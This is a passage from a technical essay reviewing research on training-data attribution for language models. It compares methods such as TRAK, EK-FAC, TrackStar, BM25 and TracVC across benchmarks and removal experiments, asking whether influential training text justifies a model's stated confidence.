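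The same factor applies to the answer under study if the output is its log-probability. It multiplies every page's score for a given question equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those pages, but it greatly affects comparisons between questions. All else being equal, an answer with probability 0.99 that rests on a training token predicted with probability 0.99 would have an influence score 2,500 times smaller than if both probabilities were 0.5. The answers that the model had learned best would therefore tend to fall below a fixed threshold for "enough influence".

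Redundancy makes saturation worse. Each additional page that states the date trains the model on it again, which pushes *p* closer to 1 and shrinks the date's gradient on every page.

### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to vary such conditions one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so that the model could learn each fact only from the documents stating it. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

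In the main task, each fact is that an invented function always returns a particular invented value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated tests. For 50 functions, the researchers varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50. They then asked for each function's output, using wording and inputs that no document contained. With five or more documents per function, the model answered every question correctly.

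The researchers scored each attribution method by its recall. If *N* documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the method's top *N* results. A random ranking would score 0.02. The table gives results for selected methods, with the original cross-entropy scores. TRAK appears twice because they tested it with gradients projected to 4,000 numbers and to 126,976.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
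|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall collapsed, but much of the drop came from compressing the gradients too far, since the wider projection kept recall at 0.51. EK-FAC declined less, and not steadily. Yu and colleagues go too far in saying that redundancy consistently degrades attribution, because several weaker methods, including SOURCE and the gradient dot product, improved slightly as documents were added, though they remained poor throughout.

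Next, the researchers added one distractor for every real document. Each distractor was a single line that matched the wording of a test question exactly and gave the same value as the answer, but for a different function. The equivalent for the Beinecke would be a page saying that another library opened in 1963. Averaged over the different numbers of documents, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06, and both versions of TRAK fell to zero. BM25 stayed at 0.96 because it heavily weights the function's rare name.

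In a harder task, the model was taught rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as sending a suitcase to "Birch" if it has a red strap. The questions used new nouns and new combinations of properties. No gradient method had a recall above 0.32 at any number of documents.

### Correcting the gradient

Yu and colleagues then made two changes. They replaced cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients, which removes the factor of 1 − *p*. They also scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. The usual average over every token can obscure a few informative words among hundreds of others.

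The table gives average recall before and after the changes. SOURCE and TRAK have no scores for individual tokens in this setup, so the researchers changed only their gradients. TRAK already uses log-odds gradients but multiplies its scores by a factor close to 1 − *p*, which the researchers removed.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Queue rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
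| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| SOURCE | 0.23 → 1.00 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.34 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.11 |

Among the six methods that had started with cross-entropy and could use both changes, gains in average recall ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product. This test used TrackStar without its optimizer and question-type corrections, so the full method might do better.

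The scores for individual tokens help explain the gains. With cross-entropy, the answer's token was at most 1.3 times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens as in the whole document, compared with 5 to 11 times for log-odds in the main task. Changing the gradients alone raised the dot product from 0.07 to 0.99 on the plain function task, so saturation seems to have been a bigger obstacle there than redundancy.

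Averaging scores over all tokens heavily favored distractors, which were only about 12 tokens long, compared with roughly 250 for a real document. With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.18 to 0.99.

A method with high recall can find the documents that state a fact, but the model's answer might not change without them. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, an older set of real facts, with the 300-million-parameter model mT5-small. They picked 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning, removed the 11,522 highest-ranked of 1.56 million training examples, and retrained eight times. With no examples removed, the model answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average.

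Log-odds gradients made the removals much more effective. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points instead of 8 for TRAK, 44 instead of 30 for EK-FAC, and 22 instead of 7 for the gradient dot product. Using only the top ten tokens made little further difference. These gains are the best evidence that the correction improves estimates of real influence, because the researchers checked these rankings by retraining.

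In the same experiment, when the researchers removed every example annotated as stating one of the 50 facts, accuracy fell by only 9 points. The annotations may have missed many of the supporting examples, or the model may have worked out the answers from general patterns. After the log-odds removals, accuracy also fell by 8 to 15 points on other questions of the same type, so some of the influential examples probably taught the form of the answer.

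### What invented facts cannot test

Invented facts give researchers a known source to look for, but the benchmark's redundancy test has a confound. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps regardless of the number of documents, so it was trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were fifty. The decline in recall could therefore reflect fewer passes over each document as well as more documents per fact. Training longer on the larger sets would help separate the two effects.

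Fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on the functions, and to 19.7% when the training data included distractors. A model that has lost so much general knowledge may store new facts differently from one that learned them gradually among trillions of other tokens.

König and colleagues make a similar point about research on memorization and privacy. Fine-tuning for many passes leads to much stronger memorization than pretraining, where a model is typically trained on each document once and often forgets the early ones. Attribution might look easier after fine-tuning because each document's effect on the model is recent, or harder because repeated training on the same documents makes saturation more severe.

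Influence estimates may also be less accurate on training sets larger than those in the main experiments, which had at most 5,000 documents. Even a modest increase in the number of facts could lower recall. With ten documents per function, EK-FAC's uncorrected recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100. The two corrections restored it to 1.00, but on the queue rules EK-FAC's corrected recall still fell from 0.70 to 0.56 when the number of rules doubled.

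All the answers were single tokens, so the benchmark doesn't cover long explanations or phrases such as "I'm fairly sure". The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and an auditor of real training data would have no known sources to help choose it.

A more realistic test would be to plant invented facts in an actual pretraining run. König and colleagues describe privacy audits that insert a random selection of test data into a single training run and use the rest as a control. A developer could do the same with facts about imaginary libraries, stating some in one document and others in fifty, and scattering the documents through the training data. The planted documents might affect one another, since they all change the same parameters. In the audits that König and colleagues review, the harm to the model ranged from negligible to a 5% drop in accuracy, depending on how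 strong the inserted signal was.

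## Whether the influential examples support the answer

The third condition for entitlement is that the influential text states or entails the answer. With real facts and real training data, the text often does neither.

### Influence and support in a full pretraining corpus

In 2024, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to rank all 365 million passages in their training set for each of 5,415 facts. Each fact linked two entities, such as Carleton College and the United States. The sample mixed rare and common facts and included only a limited number that all their models got wrong. A separate language model, trained to recognize when one text entails another, then judged the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

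The researchers also measured how much these passages affected the model. They gave the finished 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a single passage, rather than retraining it, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table averages this increase over the top ten passages. Gecko is a model that compares texts by meaning.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
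|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding support, but TrackStar's passages moved the model over 2.5 times as much.

BM25 matches words and ignores the model, so it would have returned the same passages for a model trained on something else. But if the judge was right, its result shows that at least 84.5% of the facts had support somewhere in the training set. So for at least 33% of the facts, supporting text existed but none of it was among TrackStar's top ten. Like Arthur, the model may have had good evidence available for these facts but based its answers on something else.

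The limit of ten passages could also explain this result, because it is very strict. A page ranked fiftieth out of 365 million could still have contributed a lot, especially if many pages state the same fact. The judge also made mistakes. The researchers checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. If 11% of its rejections were wrong and the errors were independent, ten rejections would include at least one mistake 69% of the time. The errors probably cluster on difficult facts, so the effect should be smaller, but 51.5% could still be well below the true figure.

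The extra training step also favors gradient methods because it measures how a passage changes the finished model, which is close to what TrackStar estimates, rather than what the passage contributed during the original training. In a smaller experiment with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences that the fact database lists as stating each fact raised the correct answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar selected. The model may have relied on other text, or it may have already learned what the listed sentences contain, so that one more step on them changed little.

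### Why influential passages may not state the fact

The same study includes a correct answer that the influential passages don't support. The model completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The top-ranked passage was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither mentions Shumye. The model seems to have associated the first name with Ethiopia and picked the capital. If so, the attribution correctly identified the passages that influenced the answer, and they showed that the answer was a guess.

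Other passages were influential for different reasons. For the question of whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which shows the form of the sentence but contains nothing about Disney. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch very likely but does not entail it. Text can also make an answer more probable in general just by mentioning it, and 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Some results were noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit, which advertised a podcast episode about the film *Happy Gilmore*.

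A strict entailment test rejects all of these passages, but an auditor should draw a different conclusion from each. The biography of another Alemayehu suggests that the model guessed. The birthplace is evidence for "Dutch" and would justify fairly high confidence in that answer. The podcast shows that the attribution method failed, and it provides almost no information about how the model reached its answer.

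The share of top passages that stated the fact also depended on how common the fact was. It was close to 40% when the two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages. It fell again for the most common facts, partly because the sample included meaningless questions, such as which country "City" is in, and perhaps because of saturation. TrackStar also ranked supporting passages higher as the models grew and trained for longer.

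Log-odds gradients and scoring by the top tokens helped TrackStar in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, and these two corrections might narrow the gap further. Chang and colleagues had got very poor results from TRAK, which uses a similar gradient, but they attributed this largely to TRAK applying its correction to whole passages instead of single tokens, and to its lack of length scaling. Nobody appears to have tried the token-level correction on a full pretraining corpus.

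### What lay behind the wrong answers

The 51.5% figure covers all 5,415 true facts, including those the model got wrong. For the 1,592 wrong answers, Chang and colleagues reran the attribution on what the model had answered. Only 28.5% of these answers had a supporting passage in the top ten.

Many of the supported answers that were marked wrong were defensible. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor" where the database had "comedian", and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the database had Australia, and both countries have one. So outright errors had support less than 28.5% of the time. Most of the influential passages for wrong answers matched only part of the question or answer, as with Alemayehu Shumye, which suggests that the model was guessing from fragments.

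The difference between 51.5% and 28.5% is encouraging, but how useful it is for accepting or flagging answers depends on how often correct answers would fail the same test. The first figure also includes true answers that the model didn't give, so the comparison is between two kinds of target rather than between the model's right and wrong answers.

### Retraining without the supporting sentences

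In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a more direct test. They trained a model, removed the sentences in its training data that could have taught it certain facts, and trained a second model on the rest. They then checked whether attribution pointed to the removed sentences for the facts that only the first model knew.

The factual questions came from BEAR, a benchmark that phrases each of 7,731 facts in three ways and offers an average of 32 possible answers. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings. Sindlinger and colleagues considered a fact supported if at least ten training sentences named both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland.

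For every supported fact that the first model knew, the researchers removed all sentences that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus. This removed 1.2% of the sentences in a corpus made from Wikipedia and 0.6% in a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

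| | Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 3,221 | 601 |
| Known by the first model | 659 | 113 |
| Lost after the removal | 261 | 52 |
| Kept after the removal | 398 | 61 |
| Newly correct after the removal | 158 | 30 |

The first Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 supported facts. Without the support, the second model missed only 261 of them, or 40%, and still answered the other 398 correctly.

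Even the 261 may overstate the effect. The second model also got 158 facts right that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to interference between answers: with most mentions of Warsaw gone, the model could no longer confuse it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Some answers would probably have changed between right and wrong in any two runs. If ordinary variation produces about as many losses as gains, the removal caused between roughly 100 and 261 of the losses. Training another model without a random 1.2% of the sentences would help narrow that range.

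### What the surviving facts imply

Random guessing can't explain the 398 remaining facts, because a model choosing at random would get all three phrasings right for only about one of the 3,221.

Informed guessing could explain many of them. The filter removed nearly every mention of the less common entities, but the second model still had 193 million sentences from which to learn what Polish names look like, which languages are widely spoken and which cities are often birthplaces. When every question comes with a list of candidates, that knowledge can be enough to rank the right one first. GPT-2 XL may have guessed Astrid Lindgren's birthplace in the same way.

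The filter also left some evidence in. It recognized entities by their names and known aliases, so it would miss a sentence that called a person "the younger brother" or used an unlisted spelling. The model could also have worked out some facts from related ones. Sindlinger and colleagues' results don't show how many of the 398 answers came from each source.

If the model would have given the same answer without the supporting sentences, then on a simple reading of the dispositional account it did not base the answer on them. But Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a fact can keep its place in the ranking with a smaller margin, so its probability may have fallen a great deal. Suppose a model gives "1963" a probability of 0.9 after reading the news item about the Beinecke and 0.3 without it. If no other year gets more than 0.2, "1963" comes first either way, but only the model that read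 the item has grounds for 0.9. A check on confidence should therefore measure the drop in probability, not just whether the answer changes.

### What the influential sentences contained

Sindlinger and colleagues then ran attribution on the facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, for which the removed sentences should have mattered most. For each fact, the methods ranked its supporting sentences among 5 million random ones.

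For the Common Corpus model, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities, and for the Wikipedia model, at most 26% did. TrackStar had the best scores. These figures are a generous measure of support, because a sentence can name Warsaw and Poland without saying that Warsaw is Poland's capital.

With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Sentences with one entity are far more common, so they had more chances to rank highly, and they may also have taught the model which answers are likely in general. Part of the result also came from the scoring method, which scales gradients to the same length and so gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A few of the remaining sentences used the same relation with another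 answer, for instance by calling a different city a capital.

The rankings do carry some information about where the Wikipedia model's knowledge came from. The top ten examples contained more of the supporting sentences when the model had learned a fact from them than when it had not, at nearly every threshold the researchers tried. The Common Corpus model showed no clear pattern, but it had few facts left to compare.

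The models had at most 356 million parameters, and the attribution used ordinary loss gradients, both of which could have lowered the scores. Still, most of the top sentences did not state the facts, even though retraining had already linked the answers, at least roughly, to the removed text.

### Facts that the model could not have guessed

Attribution found support more reliably in DATE-LM, the benchmark in which Jiao and colleagues altered documents, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google. Recall understates how well attribution did, because an auditor may need only one supporting document. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a relevant document always comes first, is a better measure for that purpose. On the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine scored 0.970, representation similarity 0.965 and BM25 0.826. On a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they scored 0.836, 0.790 and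 0.771.

Although these scores are close, the choice of gradient method mattered. The plain dot product scored only 0.303 on the larger model, so an auditor who used it would have done much better with a word search.

BM25 and representation similarity often beat attribution in earlier benchmarks, which rewarded shared words. Jiao and colleagues retrained the models without the documents that attribution had identified, and this changed the models' factual predictions the most. So in this experiment, the text that stated the altered fact was often the text that influenced the predictions.

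These results probably differ from TrackStar's partly because general knowledge doesn't help a model produce a false fact. A model can guess that a man named Alemayehu died in Addis Ababa, but it is unlikely to credit Google with a Microsoft product unless it was trained on text that does so. The same is true of the invented functions in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. Both benchmarks also had far fewer candidate documents than TrackStar's 365 million passages, which must have made the search easier. But if guessability explains much of the difference, attribution should be most useful for arbitrary facts, such as opening dates and phone numbers, and least useful for facts that follow a familiar pattern. The Beinecke's opening year falls in between, because a model could guess the decade from the architecture but would need a source for the year.

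### Indirect evidence in grammar

Text that doesn't contain an answer can still help a model learn it. The clearest experimental evidence comes from a study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical patterns. One test asked whether a model preferred "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself".

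For each pattern, the researchers set aside every sentence that their filters recognized as a direct example. They then trained new models without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss appeared for all 15 patterns in all five models.

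The removed sentences were also fairly specific to their pattern. Removing them lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," shows "themselves" agreeing with a plural noun, though it lacks the test sentence's complicated subject.

Overall, direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than about a third. Retraining confirmed that the indirect examples mattered, so judging the attribution by its share of direct examples would have underrated it. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so the filters may have let some direct examples through. The largest losses also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned, where preferences are easy to disturb.

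Sindlinger and colleagues also ran grammatical tests, where removing direct examples had a large effect. In their biggest model, accuracy on words like "himself" fell from 75% to 50%, which is chance. K-FAC's top ten sentences contained the target pattern 30% of the time for these words and 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars." Many of the other sentences were related, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" is related to "the boy hurt himself".

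Indirect evidence gives weaker support for facts than for grammar. A grammatical rule applies to new sentences, so a sentence about ESPN is a reason to expect "themselves" after "adults", but no rule connects the Beinecke's opening date with those of other libraries. Pages about other libraries might justify a guess at the decade, but not 0.9 confidence in a single year.

### Answers that no document states

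Arithmetic also has rules, and a model that has learned them can answer questions nobody has written down. For each of Cohere's two models, Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 that required calculation. They give the year the Beinecke opened as an example of how obscure the larger model's factual questions were.

For each question, the researchers searched for the correct answer in the 500 most influential of the 5 million documents in their sample. Another language model read the documents, and the researchers checked its findings. The answer appeared for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. It was sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese, so an English word search could easily miss it. For the calculations, they found the answer only twice with the 7B model, both times by combining steps from separate documents, and never with the 35B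 model.

The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, so the 55% with support includes wrong answers as well as correct ones. Their small sample of the training data would also have missed many supporting pages. The larger model's lower figure may simply reflect its harder questions.

Missing data explains the arithmetic results less well. For 13 of the 20 questions of the type (7 − 4) × 7, the sample contained the answer to at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500. The models apparently made little use of those documents.

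Worked procedures ranked high instead. Twenty questions asked for the slope of the line through two points, which is

$$\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}$$

Documents that gave this formula or implemented it in code appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, even though the numbers were different. Similar wording was probably not the main cause of this correlation, because it was absent for most control questions, which looked like the calculations but required no reasoning. It was also mostly absent for factual questions.

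### Whether entitlement requires a supporting document

A model can be entitled to confidence even if no training document supports its answer. For example, in 2026, AI models proved statements that had been open for decades, and their training data can't have contained proofs that nobody had found. Some of the results were verified by proof checkers, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but after that, a checked proof is a much better reason for confidence than a web page.

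The requirement can't distinguish a careful proof from a lucky guess if textbooks count as support for the new theorem just because they contain the axioms that entail it. A defender of the requirement might count them this way, but the same axioms entail every theorem a model could correctly guess, so the textbooks would support the guess and the proof equally well.

The basis for the model's confidence depends on when the model states it. After the checker accepts the proof, the model has excellent evidence from the checker's output, not from training. Before that, its confidence can rest only on how reliable its method is, which is the reliabilist route to entitlement.

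Attribution might still help by showing that the model used a sound procedure. If the documents that influenced a slope calculation explain the correct formula, that is some reason to think the model used it. Ruis and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this idea, but they only partly support it. The influential documents were relevant and recurred across questions, and they suggest that the models weren't simply recalling stored answers.

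But a model can be influenced by a relevant document and still follow the procedure incorrectly. One influential page in the study was a multiple-choice question that listed the correct slope formula next to an incorrect one with plus signs. A model could have learned either formula from that page. Even with the right formula, it could make a subtraction error. An auditor could find out more by giving the model a few hundred new slope problems and counting the correct answers, which would also take far less computation than attribution.

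There is even less evidence for research mathematics. Ruis and colleagues studied subtraction, multiplication, slopes and simple equations, on tasks where the models were at least 80% accurate. A long proof may combine ideas from thousands of documents, each with a tiny influence. Attribution might identify the techniques a model used, but the proof would still be the reason to believe the theorem.

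### When the supporting text is false

The documents that attribution correctly identified in DATE-LM were deliberately false. A model that learned from them that Google made a Microsoft product would pass the search for support, the influence test and the entailment test.

On the evidentialist view, such a model could be entitled to its confidence, just as a person can be justified in believing a well-sourced newspaper report that turns out to be wrong. Users may find that unsatisfying, since they care mainly about whether the answer is right. For them, attribution is more useful for showing where a claim came from. For example, a developer who traces a wrong answer to a parody site can remove that page from the training data.

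False text may not be the main cause of errors on simple facts. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 wrong answers and found a supporting passage among the ten top-ranked passages for 28.5% of them. False pages could account for at most that share, unless the ranking or the judge missed some passages, and many of those answers were defensible. Guessing seems to have been a much larger problem. False text could matter more for medical myths or political rumors, which many pages repeat and which a model could learn thoroughly.

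All of these tests look for text that agrees with the answer, so they can also miss text that contradicts it. Suppose twenty pages give 1963 as the year the Beinecke opened and twenty give 1964. If a model answers "1963" with 0.9 confidence, the pages that support its answer may well have influenced it, but the evidence as a whole doesn't justify 0.9. An auditor should therefore also search for pages that give other opening years, and read them.

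## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

Even if the Connecticut Public item taught a model to answer "1963", the model may have learned to write "0.9" from pages that have nothing to do with libraries. In January 2026, Xia and colleagues published TracVC (tracing verbalized confidence), a method that applies attribution to the confidence statement itself.

### How TracVC works

1. The model answers a question, giving only the answer.
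2. A second prompt asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0.
3. BM25 fetches ten training texts that share words with the question and answer (content texts) and ten that share words with the second prompt and the model's number (confidence texts).
4. A program scores each text by its gradient cosine with the whole exchange, a simplification of TracIn.
5. The program compares every content text with every confidence text, which makes 100 comparisons per question, and counts how often each kind has the higher score.

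For the Beinecke question, the content texts would probably include the news item and the architectural guide. The confidence texts might include a statistics lesson or a forum post about estimating probabilities.

Xia and colleagues then add up the comparisons over all the questions and report a ratio:

$$\mathrm{ccr}=\frac{\text{comparisons in which the content text scores higher}}{\text{comparisons in which the confidence text scores higher}}$$

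If the ratio is *r*, content texts won *r*/(1 + *r*) of the comparisons, so a ratio of 0.78 means they won 44%. When the ratio is above 1, Xia and colleagues regard the model's confidence as grounded more in content than in generic confidence wording.

The researchers used 4,817 questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and searched the pretraining and post-training data separately. The table gives the ratio for each of the three OLMo models and, in brackets, the share of comparisons that content texts won. For the last column, they removed the stated confidence number from each exchange before computing the exchange's gradient.

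| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both | Both, without the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 (43%) | 0.80 (44%) | 0.78 (44%) | 0.75 (43%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 (53%) | 1.72 (63%) | 1.42 (59%) | 1.41 (59%) |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 (53%) | 1.22 (55%) | 1.16 (54%) | 1.17 (54%) |

OLMo2-13B's combined ratio was below 1 on all five question sets. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may be imitating expressions of certainty without relying on relevant content. The difference is consistent but modest, since content texts still won more than 40% of comparisons.

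### Size, correctness and training stage

The larger OLMo 2 model had the lower ratio. Xia and colleagues tentatively attribute this to larger models being more sensitive to style, but the comparison included only one 13B model, so their explanation is little more than a guess. The result still counts against assuming that a bigger model's confidence is better grounded.

OLMo2-13B also had higher ratios on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong, as one would expect if the ratio measured well-founded confidence. The two smaller models didn't show this pattern, and a model's ratio on a question set didn't correlate significantly with its accuracy on that set.

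Xia and colleagues tested checkpoints from three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model towards preferred answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The later stages raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it for both OLMo 2 models. The ratio generally stayed on the same side of 1, so Xia and colleagues suspect that pretraining matters more.

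The result for OLMo2-13B depends on how one summarizes the scores. Confidence texts scored higher in most comparisons, but content texts had the higher average. For example, if confidence texts always scored 0.05, and content texts scored 0.20 on 40 questions and 0.01 on 60, the content texts would have the higher average, 0.086, but the lower score in 60% of comparisons. A ratio below 1 could therefore describe a model that relies heavily on content for some questions and hardly at all for others. An auditor couldn't tell from the ratio which kind of question the Beinecke one is.

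Xia and colleagues intend the ratio only for groups of questions, because individual influence scores are noisy. They also didn't retrain any model to test their scores.

### What the score responds to

The last column of the table shows that leaving out the stated number hardly changes the ratio. This is meant to show that the method is robust, because the result doesn't depend on which number the model gave. But the method is supposed to explain that number, and so little change means the score must mostly reflect the rest of the exchange.

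The formula makes this likely because it uses the loss on the question, the answer, the second prompt and the number together, and the second prompt alone is 21 words long. A better target would be the log-probability of "0.9" by itself, or the difference between the log-probabilities of "0.9" and "0.5". The difference would discount texts that merely teach the model to reply with a decimal.

TracVC also computes gradients only for the input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. A token's embedding has a nonzero gradient only if the token occurs in the text. The cosine between a training text *d* and the exchange *x* is therefore a sum over the tokens they share:

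$$\cos(d,x)=\frac{\sum_{w\in d\cap x} g_w(d)^\top g_w(x)}{\lVert g(d)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

Here *g*_w is the gradient for token *w*, and the gradient lengths in the denominator include all the tokens in each text. Suppose the shared tokens account for 10% of a news article's squared gradient length and 50% of the exchange's. Then the cosine can't exceed √(0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.22, even if the article states the answer. So TracVC first selects texts by the words they share with the exchange and then scores them only through shared tokens.

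There is a reasonable case for using the embeddings. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) showed that the embeddings' gradients also carry information about context, because they pass through all the higher layers. In tests that removed influential examples and retrained the model, scores from the embeddings did 4 to 10 times better than scores from the last layer. The method can even link texts that share no ordinary words, because they share start and end tokens. But these tests used text classifiers, and nobody has shown that the same scores predict what makes a language model write "0.9".

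The ratio also depends on fewer texts than one would expect from the number of questions. The second prompt never changes, so questions with the same stated number have the same BM25 query and the same ten confidence texts. If a model used only ten different numbers, there would be at most 100 confidence texts from each body of data for all 4,817 questions. A few unusual texts could therefore shift the whole result.

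### What the top-ranked texts contained

Xia's doctoral thesis, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (2026), which includes the TracVC paper, prints some of the highest-scoring texts. When asked who escaped from Alcatraz, OLMo2-13B answered "John Anglin" and gave a confidence of 0.8. Its top pretraining text was documentation for speech-recognition software, which mentions a confidence "between 0.0 and 1.0". The cosine was only 0.011, so this is weak evidence that the model was imitating the text. For the two smaller models, the top pretraining texts described the escape and scored above 0.2.

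OLMo2-13B's top post-training text for the same question scored higher, at 0.029. It was a grammar exercise about the sentence "Alcatraz Versus the Evil Librarians is published in Hardcover". TracVC counts the exercise as content because it shares the word "Alcatraz" with the question. For one of the smaller models, which had named Frank Morris as the escapee, the top post-training text was about the V. C. Morris Gift Shop, designed by Frank Lloyd Wright. A high ratio can therefore come from texts that don't support the answer.

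The confidence texts are just as mixed. In one, a user asks how likely it is that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, and an assistant answers close to 100%. This text could teach a model to state high probabilities for everything, or only for facts it has learned well. Only the first would be a problem, but the influence score would be the same in either case.

### Whether TracVC searched the right data

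Xia and colleagues used an existing index of Dolma 1.7, a public collection of text, for pretraining data. Their paper lists Dolma 1.7 as the pretraining data for all the OLMo models, but the developer's report on OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lists different data for that model. Of the 3.90 trillion tokens in its main pretraining mix, 3.71 trillion come from web pages in another collection, DCLM-Baseline. The academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text from Dolma amount to about 107 billion tokens, or less than 3%.

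The overlap is probably larger than that, because both collections include web pages from Common Crawl. Even so, some of the "pretraining texts" that TracVC scored for OLMo 2 may never have been in its training data. The method would not reveal this, since a program can compute a gradient for any text, including one the model never trained on, and the cosine for such a text measures only similarity.

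The index doesn't quite match OLMo-7B's training data either. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B Instruct* names Dolma without a version, but the dataset's page, Ai2's *Dolma* (2023), lists a sample of version 1.5 as the training data for OLMo-7B. Version 1.7 added new sources and filtered the old ones differently.

The post-training results don't have this problem, because Xia and colleagues built those indexes from the datasets each model's developers used. OLMo2-13B still had a ratio of 0.80 there, compared with 1.72 for OLMo2-7B. The wrong index is a good reason to disregard the pretraining results for the OLMo 2 models, but it can't explain why their post-training ratios differ.

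### Gradients can follow format instead of content

A more basic problem is that two texts may have similar gradients because they have the same form. Kim, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) by putting each of five sets of questions, on subjects from trivia to computer code, into seven answer formats. These included true or false, four options labelled A to D, and JSON, a structured format that programs can read. With the resulting 35 datasets, they could change either the task or the format while keeping the other fixed.

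They computed the gradient of the loss on each answer, for 64 examples per dataset, and averaged the cosines between datasets. Gradients vary a lot within a dataset, which lowers these averages, so they corrected for that variation. If *c*_A and *c*_B are the average cosines within two datasets and *ĉ* is the average between them, the corrected similarity is

$$\tilde{c}=\frac{\hat{c}}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

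For example, if the average cosine is 0.25 within each dataset and 0.10 between them, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

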